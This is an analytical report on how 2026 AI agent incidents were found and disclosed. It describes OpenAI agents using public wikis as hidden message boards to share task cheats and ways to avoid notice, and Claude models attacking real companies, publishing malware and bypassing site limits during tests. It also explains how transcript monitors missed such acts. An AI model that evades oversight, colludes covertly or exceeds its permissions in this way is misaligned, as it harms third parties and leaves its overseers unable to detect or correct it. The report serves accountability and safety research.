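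Hugging Face's July announcement mentions neither episode. An agent with a genuine user's token looks much like that user, so even a company with good monitoring could easily miss it. OpenAI had a better chance to notice. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. The staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of what that team had seen. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

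### The German wiki

In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. On 4 September, the day the researchers published their report, Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

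The agents had been using the wiki as a message board since May, exchanging answers, ways to cheat on their tasks and ways to avoid notice. Nightingale, the AI safety nonprofit that Von Arx runs, thinks the agents were working on hard research questions and had permission to read the web but not to post on it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, also describes the task as a test of web research. If that is right, the case differs from the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents were taking a hacking test with safeguards reduced, so one could blame the test. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that the wiki case suggests the problem extends beyond such tests.

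The incident did much less damage than the Hugging Face breach. Olejnik thought some attempts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed this. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and the agents responded by making new ones.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The wiki's records also suggest that OpenAI knew. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this to mean that employees had found the messages and shut the agents down. Reuters describes repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, but these show only that someone at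 the company eventually looked at the wiki. Visits before the activity stopped would be better evidence that OpenAI ended it.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story appeared, but did not say when it had learned of it. The European Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but declined to say when, so a regulator may have known about the incident before the public did. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

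### The search for more sites

Within hours of the report, other people were finding more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search other sites for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers, who organised on the chat platform Discord as Swarmchasers, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts.

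Reuters then reviewed the work of six investigators or groups and reported several different totals in an article carried by The Standard. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites that the agents had used between May and July. Von Arx's group counted credible finds on 23 sites. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found traces on at least ten. The lists overlap, so the totals can't be added together. Reuters couldn't verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to put the total above ten, and most identified the same core of wikis, text-sharing sites and two university link shorteners (services that shorten web addresses).

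Many of the sites were obscure, such as a wiki for chemistry students that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, agents edited it almost 30 times between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. DeGraff also found that agents had collected access keys left exposed online and used them to query the FBI's public crime statistics. The agents got around limits meant to keep automated software out, but they didn't enter a private FBI database. A record of these queries, including one person's key, ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University.

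Reuters called the activity closer to spam than to hacking. It was about as easy to find as spam, because the agents had to leave messages where other agents, and therefore people, could read them. The message board inside OpenAI's own systems served a similar purpose, but no outsider could have found it.

Several site owners heard from OpenAI only after journalists got involved. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, at first told Reuters that the company hadn't contacted him. He received an unsigned email a few hours after Reuters put its findings to OpenAI, and said it fell "considerably short" of what he expected. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, said shortly after the story appeared that OpenAI had now contacted it about "possible activity". Press attention seems to have sped up notification as well as disclosure,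 though OpenAI may already have been preparing some of these messages.

### How investigators trace agents to a developer

Investigators who find strange messages on a website have to show that AI agents wrote them, and then whose agents they were. The first part was fairly easy on DseWiki, because the edits came faster than people could type, they dealt with the sort of technical questions developers use to test models, and their writers called themselves agents.

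Several weaker clues linked the agents to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names like "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Much of the activity in the server logs came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. The visits from OpenAI employees were stronger evidence, since few of them would have had any other reason to visit a dormant German wiki. Together these clues made a strong circumstantial case, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

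On the other sites, investigators mostly looked for connections to the wiki. Some found identical strings of data on the wiki and another site from around the same time, and others matched usernames or unusual research questions. A long identical string is good evidence that the same group of agents used both sites. A shared question is weaker evidence, because agents from two developers could be working on the same public test. Anyone could also have planted the wiki's phrases elsewhere after the report appeared, but this is unlikely on sites with a reliable edit history, because most of the messages seem to date from between May and July.

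The core sites that several groups found separately are therefore very probably OpenAI's, but the rest are less certain. Axios reported on 10 September that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. A count such as CivAI's 18 is best read as one group's careful estimate.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes breaches of Australian public health websites in which OpenAI's models opened public and non-public files. This makes the case more serious than the message boards, where the agents mainly wrote on sites open to anyone.

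Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI sent its first notice to a public email address on 10 September. According to Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, a Romanian account of the same Financial Times reporting, the message took another five days to reach the country's cybersecurity department. TechRadar reported an 84-day delay, which would date the breach to about 18 June and mean that the people responsible for responding learned of it almost three months after it happened.

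OpenAI could have avoided those last five days, because a company of its size could have found a contact in the Australian government's cybersecurity service. Governments could make finding a contact easier by publishing one address for such notices. OpenAI later conceded that it should have handled its response better. OpenAI reported the incident to the victim, so no outsider had to discover it, but the Australian public heard about the delay from their prime minister.

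The attribution is reliable because OpenAI itself sent the notice. Transluce, an AI research group, reported in late September that the breach was part of a broader wave of bots collecting data from websites for training exercises.

### Fifty-five organisations

Reports of the Australian breach, and of another at the US Department of Education, prompted Asymmetric Security to start its own investigation. Asymmetric is a startup that does digital forensics, the reconstruction of events from computer records. It published initial findings within days and a longer account on 1 October. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric linked OpenAI's agents to the websites of 55 organisations between March and 20 September. Asymmetric said most of the data the agents collected was public.

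The number needs some care because Asymmetric's list includes cases where agents only collected public data, which may not have crossed any boundary set by the website's owner. In other cases, which look worse, Asymmetric found that agents had tried to locate exposed configuration files and create accounts, and had accessed some test environments. Descriptions of its findings also differ. Smalley includes the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, among the sites from which agents took data. El Balad's *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة*, an Egyptian news report, lists both among a wider set of sites that the agents scanned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, also on the list, said that the agents had not accessed any private information.

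Asymmetric worked entirely from public records, some of which the agents had deleted or made inaccessible. Its researchers therefore couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. They also couldn't tell whether the agents had deliberately concealed their activity or whether the missing records were a side effect of test restrictions. OpenAI might be able to answer both questions. Zainab Ali Majid, one of Asymmetric's founders, pointed out that OpenAI holds the agents' reasoning records, while victims have only some records of their own.

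OpenAI didn't confirm the list. It said it was comparing outside findings with its own, and that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, including visits to government websites that models treat as reliable sources. But it also said it had notified more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised access by its models, nearly twice as many as Asymmetric had found. It added that a notice did not mean agents had seen private information or compromised a system. The two totals measure different things and the lists may not fully overlap, but a search of public records probably missed many of the organisations OpenAI notified.

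### OpenAI's reasons for the delays

One of OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing the wiki incident earlier, a spokesperson told Reuters, was that it had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach. This explains why the incident was missing from the August report, but not why OpenAI didn't publish it separately.

After the story appeared, OpenAI said that it regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment and that it had already disclosed similar cases. The second claim was partly right. On 26 August, nine days before the Reuters story, OpenAI had written that agents sometimes left notes for one another in "some external system", and gave a made-up web address as an example. An expert could have inferred that OpenAI's agents were sending messages in places where they shouldn't. But the description didn't reveal that they had made thousands of edits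 to a stranger's website, and the website's owner couldn't have recognised it from the description.

OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and promised to publish a reporting framework. This is fair, and a standard would help with borderline cases, such as a single stray post on a public wiki. But fifteen thousand edits over about two months clearly warranted disclosure, and OpenAI could have told the wiki's owner without waiting for a standard. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the report on the wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed the incident immediately.

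Accuracy is a better argument for some delay. OpenAI said its priority was to give affected organisations accurate and useful information. An early notice may be wrong about which systems the agents reached, and vague warnings may cause many unnecessary investigations. But a developer can send a short warning first and the details later. OpenAI did roughly this with Hugging Face, telling the company on the day it found the connection and publishing a full report five weeks later.

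OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, which Hugging Face had already announced, within a day of finding the link. It said nothing about the wiki incident, which the wiki's owners had not announced, until a journalist published the story. Severity explains part of the difference, since a company would give priority to a serious intrusion over something like spam. The pattern also fits the economic models, in which a firm is more willing to speak when outsiders already know it has something to report. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

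### What outsiders miss

Outsiders can discover an incident if the victim is watching or the agents leave public traces. Hugging Face had a security team, monitoring software and the expertise to analyse thousands of automated actions, but a teacher with an old chemistry wiki has none of these. Reuters contacted the owners of several of the obscure sites and none replied, so some may still not know that agents used their pages.

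An incident can also stay hidden after someone notices something odd. DseWiki's moderators saw the agents' pages in June and deleted them, much as the Philadelphia police's filter treated a false tip from an AI model as spam. The moderators saw a nuisance on one small website and had no way of knowing that the same thing was happening on others. It became known as an AI incident only when researchers looking for agents came across the messages. Deleting unwanted pages is sensible, but it can destroy evidence if the site keeps no edit history.

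The searches were best at finding agents that wrote things in public. Transcripts matter most for incidents that are harder for outsiders to detect. An agent that only reads files leaves most of its traces in the private logs of the site it visits, and many small sites don't keep those logs for long. An agent that logs in with a real user's details may look like an ordinary visitor. If an agent crosses a boundary inside its developer's own network, outsiders may see nothing.

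Volunteers also searched by looking for matches to the names and phrases on the German wiki, so they were bound to find mainly agents from the same group. Another developer's agents, with different habits and no tell-tale names, could have been active on the same websites without being found. The large number of finds linked to OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its agents misbehave more often than competitors' agents.

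Outsiders also tend to find incidents late. The agents began using the German wiki in May, and researchers found them in late August, after the activity had stopped. Asymmetric began its investigation in late September and covered activity going back to March. Such searches can correct the public record and force a developer to answer questions, but these came too late to prevent most of the activity they uncovered.

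## Incidents found in developers' records and by outside testers

Victims and volunteers have to work from the traces that agents leave outside the developer's systems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its own stored transcripts for unnoticed incidents. By the second day it had found three intrusions that the company, its testing partner and at least two of the three victims had missed.

### Anthropic's July review

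OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of its role in the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Staff began the review on 23 July, found transcripts that day suggesting internet access, and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July they had identified all three incidents. On 27 July Anthropic notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environments. It published its account on 30 July.

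The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In one exercise, the made-up company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it in the hour or so it was there. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into the company's systems. In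 the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. On 2 September Casar (2026), one of the members of Congress who had also questioned OpenAI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

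Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the main reason. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can find common problems but tends to miss rare ones. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A reviewer, human or automated, would still have had to recognise the problem in the transcript.

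The review took a week from start to publication, which is fast. The longest delay for the victims was between Friday, when Anthropic identified the incidents, and Monday, when it told them. The intrusions were already weeks or months old, so the delay probably made little difference, but a short warning on Friday would have let the victims change any leaked login details sooner.

### The fourth incident

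In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion in transcripts that the July search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally disabled its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried eight times to quit and couldn't, so it looked for other ways to finish. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine, where it changed settings and viewed one person's personal information.

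Anthropic said it had used an "agentic search" in July, in which an AI agent searched the transcripts, because there were so many of them and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search covered runs in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments had internet access, so a search based on the same beliefs was likely to miss some of the most important runs.

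Anthropic found the fourth incident before METR had investigated anything, because it had to assemble a complete set of records for METR. Doing so turned out to be a better check than the original search. Developers could get some of this benefit without an outside investigator by having a second team assemble the same records independently and comparing the two lists.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September. Its post of 31 August had mentioned only three. In a letter of 2 September, Casar asked what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. He had first asked in a letter of 10 August and considered the reply of 24 August insufficient. Anthropic says it discovered the missing transcripts in August but does not say when it recognised the intrusion in them. It may not have known of the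 fourth incident on 31 August, or it may have known and wanted to finish checking. Either way, it could have said by then that its first search had missed some records and that the count might rise.

### The wider search

After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They came from its Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, from many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and from training environments. They also included the logs of subagents, which are models that do part of a task for another model.

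The search first scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This design fixes the main fault of the July search because it looks for evidence of internet access in the transcripts themselves, rather than relying on what staff believed about the environments. A model had to read the transcripts, since a person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 working years, and the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

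The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but only weak evidence that it works, because the people who designed it knew about those cases and would hardly have accepted a method that missed them. A harder test would be to plant invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts, without telling the team that runs the search, and count how many the team finds.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The monitors found no case of a model escaping the company's own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to reach outside systems. They did find several faults in how staff had set up sandboxes, which models had exploited without harming any outside system. These were hazards, and some may have been near misses. Anthropic described them in two sentences of a long post. That is more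 than most developers publish about such events, but too little for another company to check whether it has the same faults.

### How log searches go wrong

The search looked for internet access, so it would miss any incident that didn't involve the internet. If an agent deletes files or reads private data inside the developer's own network, its transcript may contain no public address, and the first stage would discard it. The search would also miss incidents in transcripts outside the 481 million it covered. It included "many" non-cybersecurity evaluations, which implies that it left some out.

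The model that reads the flagged transcripts can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested this with one of its offline monitors, which uses Claude to review transcripts after a run. The monitor does a similar job to the separate tool Anthropic used for the big search. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident with the malicious software, too few to raise the alarm. The monitor classed the activity as allowed because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

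Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, however. The same monitor would have caught the research model's intrusion, but only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. Developers could run a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate any transcript that either run flags. This would cost more and produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, staff would have to examine 9,200 false alarms for every 9.2 million transcripts.

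People who get many false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found this in a related system, which checks training environments for faults that reward cheating. Human reviewers sometimes rejected correct warnings as false positives, so some faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A search may also fail because the records it relies on are incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, intended for internal use, that turned off the blocking and logging of dangerous requests. About 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anyone who searched the usual log of flagged conversations would have found none from this group and might have concluded that it had made no dangerous requests. Anthropic could review the exchanges later only because it still had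 the raw transcripts.

### How the explanation changed

Anthropic's explanation of the first three incidents changed, as did its count. On 30 July the company judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs a model through a test. The models' reasoning had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they believed this, "arguably reasonably". It noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real system. Anthropic called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three cases couldn't establish a trend.

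Journalists that day had little to rely on besides Anthropic's July account. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), for example, concluded that the models had stayed focused on their tests and had not pursued independent goals. Anthropic's later analysis supported that part of the account, finding no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence.

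By 31 August the company attributed the incidents to two alignment problems as well as to poor operational security. Its 9 September assessment called the models' behaviour misaligned and gave the evidence, most of which concerns Mythos 5. Staff showed each piece of information the model had received during the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies classified 79% of these items as probable signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way during the incident. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but mostly didn't do so while pursuing its task.

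In another experiment, staff restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious software, and changed the evidence it saw. With stronger signs that the network was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took the forbidden action in about 45% of replays in both cases. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

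The newest model's decision to stop attacking also became less encouraging when Anthropic replayed that run from earlier points. The model kept attacking in most of the replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

The investigation went beyond the open internet connection to a decision made in training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is blocked. It chose the version trained without the exercises because employees found it more usable and its results on alignment tests were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

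These experiments are limited because edited replays don't perfectly reproduce the original situation and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The incidents would not have happened in sealed test environments, so the July account correctly identified the unsealed environments as one cause, but it played down the other cause too readily.

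Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed, and explained that its wish to disclose promptly had limited the early analysis. Between July and September, the reported number of incidents rose, the earliest known date moved back from April to January, and the models' conduct came to look worse, all of which reflected badly on the company. Anthropic published these corrections itself, so they don't prove that it slanted its first report. But the material most readily available in the first week was the models' own reasoning, which amounted to justifications for their actions that also happened to suit Anthropic.

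A developer can report quickly without repeating this mistake if it separates what happened from why. Most of Anthropic's factual claims about which models had done what, and to how many systems, held up, but its views on the cause did not. In a first report, a developer could therefore give the events, the dates and the records searched, describe the count as provisional, and leave the cause open. Small factual errors will still get through, even in reports that aren't rushed. The September assessment took six weeks and still needed a correction the day after it was published, because it had overstated how long the malicious software stayed online and how many systems the research model had entered.

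### The October disclosures

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises the others. After a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculations there. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form but submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the fee, once in an evaluation and once while working for a company researcher.

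That last case came from ordinary internal use, so the July review of cybersecurity tests could not have found it. Most of the other cases came from tests in which Anthropic had deliberately allowed internet access. The result of a search depends heavily on the severity threshold. In September the company could truthfully report no further cases "of similar or worse severity", and a month later it had a list of milder ones. Readers of the September statement could not tell whether there were no milder cases or hundreds. Anthropic plans to publish more as it reviews further transcripts, including those from its own staff's use of Claude.

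The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications. Accounts conflict on when Claude filed 19 of them. PJ Media, an opinion site, cites a State Department official who dated those 19 to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which draws on foreign press reports, also dates the single application to May 2026 but puts the other 19 in August 2026.

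If the earlier date is right, the failure was mainly one of detection, because 19 false applications sat in a government system for more than a year before anyone recognised them. They would also predate every other incident that Anthropic has dated. If the later date is right, the failure was mainly one of prevention, because Anthropic's models filed the applications after the July review had begun, when the company already knew that its agents had been reaching systems they shouldn't. PJ Media's version is somewhat more likely because its source is more specific.

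According to a White House statement in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic discovered the cases in late September. It informed the White House about two weeks later, on 9 October. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The restriction previously applied only to cybersecurity tests and some others it considered high-risk.

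### Outside testers

Developers hire outside testers because they can offer more varied tests than developers could build themselves and have less reason to be lenient. A tester might also notice an incident that the developer has missed. Irregular built the evaluations behind all four Anthropic cases but did not notice the incidents. Anthropic said that neither company knew about the open internet connection until the July review.

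Irregular knew how it had configured the environments, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Comparing the configuration with what the models were told would have exposed the contradiction before any model started work. Afterwards, network logs would have shown traffic leaving a supposedly sealed environment. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected the network logs, who, if anyone, had been responsible for reading them, and whether staff at either company had seen anything odd before 23 July. These are good questions, because two organisations that share a task can each easily assume that the other is doing it.

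Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to seal test environments by default and to confirm before each evaluation that the seal holds. Testers should also check that each exercise has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. Instructions should state limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, which may be false. A monitor should follow each run and, if the model goes out of bounds, alert a person and end the exercise. These rules would probably have prevented all four incidents, and the live monitoring would have given testers a much better chance of discovering the next one themselves.

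On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its own testing. Its researchers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that, according to AISI, the model did not escape its sandbox and the institute found no real-world harm. The public learned of the incident from AISI before Anthropic described it briefly on 31 August. Anthropic left the incident out of its long assessment of 9 September but promised to analyse those transcripts later.

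AISI published the incident even though it apparently harmed nobody and AISI, which had run the test, had to admit that its own precautions had failed. As a public body, AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, although it needs their cooperation to test models before release. A commercial tester that published such an incident would risk annoying a client and drawing attention to its own mistake.

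Testers can also search their own records. METR (2026) announced on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update. The announcement came in a post about two unrelated episodes in which human attackers had targeted METR's systems. A clean result from a first scan deserves some caution, given what Anthropic's first scan missed.

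### METR's access to Anthropic

METR analysed the Hugging Face breach in August, and by 9 September it had signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four Claude incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they end in early November 2026.

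The terms let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for earlier signs of the same behaviour and for cases that Anthropic overlooked. It can also interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. They might know whether somebody noticed a problem and decided not to pass it on, which transcripts can't show.

An investigator who sees only the transcripts that a developer selects depends on the developer to find the right ones, and that step went wrong in July. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* on 16 October that METR's researchers were getting the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its employees, for safety reviews. Investigators with such access can run their own searches. Abdullahi also notes that the arrangement raises questions about independence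 and transparency. Researchers who work inside a company get to know its staff and need its goodwill to stay, and both could soften their conclusions.

An investigator may be allowed to see confidential material but not to publish it. A developer has legitimate reasons to keep some things private, such as the names of victims, unrepaired security flaws and details of unreleased models. But if it can also remove embarrassing findings, the public learns little from the investigator's access. Casar asked Anthropic to commit to releasing METR's findings in full and to say by what date. A reasonable compromise would let the developer remove listed kinds of information, and let the investigator state publicly how much the developer removed and whether the cuts changed the conclusions.

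### When the tester and the developer both know

After an incident in an outside test, the tester and the developer may each expect the other to report it, and each may also prefer to keep it quiet. In the Irregular cases, the tester had left a connection open and the developer's models had attacked third parties, so the incidents reflected badly on both.

In July, Anthropic itself told the victims and published the account, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. There is a good argument that the developer should normally handle disclosure. It has the transcripts, so it knows best what the model did and to whom, and it can check whether the same model has done similar things elsewhere. A tester that publishes on its own may get the facts wrong or reveal details of an unreleased model.

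But if only the developer may disclose an incident, the public depends entirely on the developer's judgement and speed. A tester that knows of an incident could shorten delays like the four months before Google confirmed the Gemini breach, if its contract allows it to disclose what it knows.

Victims shouldn't have to wait while the developer and the tester decide who will disclose an incident. They need to know which of their systems an agent entered and when, and either company can tell them that without explaining the cause or naming the model. Contracts could therefore require whichever company discovers an incident to tell the other company and the victim at once. The developer could then have the first chance to inform the public, and the tester would be free to publish after a fixed period, which should be long enough to repair any security flaw. The tester would still leave out the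 developer's trade secrets.

Confidentiality clauses need a separate exception for hazards. A tester often works for several developers and may reuse the same environment, or the same faulty setting, with all of them. If it finds a fault while working for one client and a clause prevents it from telling another, the second client's models may go on to attack someone through an opening the tester already knows about. The tester could describe the fault without identifying the first client or its model.

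Anthropic's published rules for testers require a monitor to alert a person when a model goes out of bounds, but they don't specify whom that person should tell.

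## Employees who report or leak

A transcript can show what an AI model did, but not how managers responded after someone read it. Employees may know when the company discovered an incident, who wanted to warn the victim and why others preferred to wait. These facts distinguish a withheld incident from an unnoticed one, and outsiders usually can't get them anywhere else.

Google's employees could have explained whether the company was slow to confirm its Gemini breach because it was investigating or because it was just keeping quiet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. The four companies disclosed this separately, and Google was the last to do so, in September.

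Employees also see the incidents that companies set aside at triage. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may prove trivial, but only people inside a company can check which ones it set aside and why.

An employee who thinks the company should have disclosed an incident can use an internal reporting channel, write to the board, go to a regulator, talk to a journalist or resign publicly.

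### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million. OpenAI withdrew the terms after journalists wrote about them in May 2024.

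On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared mostly did not involve breaking the law. Several OpenAI employees signed anonymously for fear of retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024).

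In July some employees complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. According to JoongAng Ilbo's *직원들 입 막고, 사고는 쉬쉬... 브레이크 사라진 오픈AI, 이대로 괜찮나*, a Korean news report, their letter said the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything. This complaint had a firmer legal basis than the open letter, because an SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to contact the agency.

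This exposed contracts that could have kept incidents hidden, and it freed some former employees to talk. It did not reveal a specific incident, and it is not known how much undisclosed information those employees had.

### The 2023 intrusion

On 4 July 2024 the New York Times reported that in early 2023 a hacker had entered an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed technical details of the company's models. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish account of the story, OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, the FBI or any other authority, because it reasoned that the forum held no customer data. The hacker did not obtain login details for other systems.

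This was an ordinary cybersecurity incident with a human intruder, not an AI incident. But it is one of the clearest examples of an AI developer withholding an incident, because OpenAI's staff and directors had known about it for more than a year when insiders told a newspaper.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner had argued that OpenAI's security left it open to worse intrusions by foreign states. He called his dismissal political, while OpenAI said it had nothing to do with his views on security.

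### Incidents that insiders revealed in 2026

In February 2026, four people told the Financial Times about a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Engineers had let an AI coding agent called Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. The insiders were therefore right about the outage, and the dispute is over its cause. Both explanations can be true, because the agent chose to delete the environment and the engineer's permissions allowed it to.

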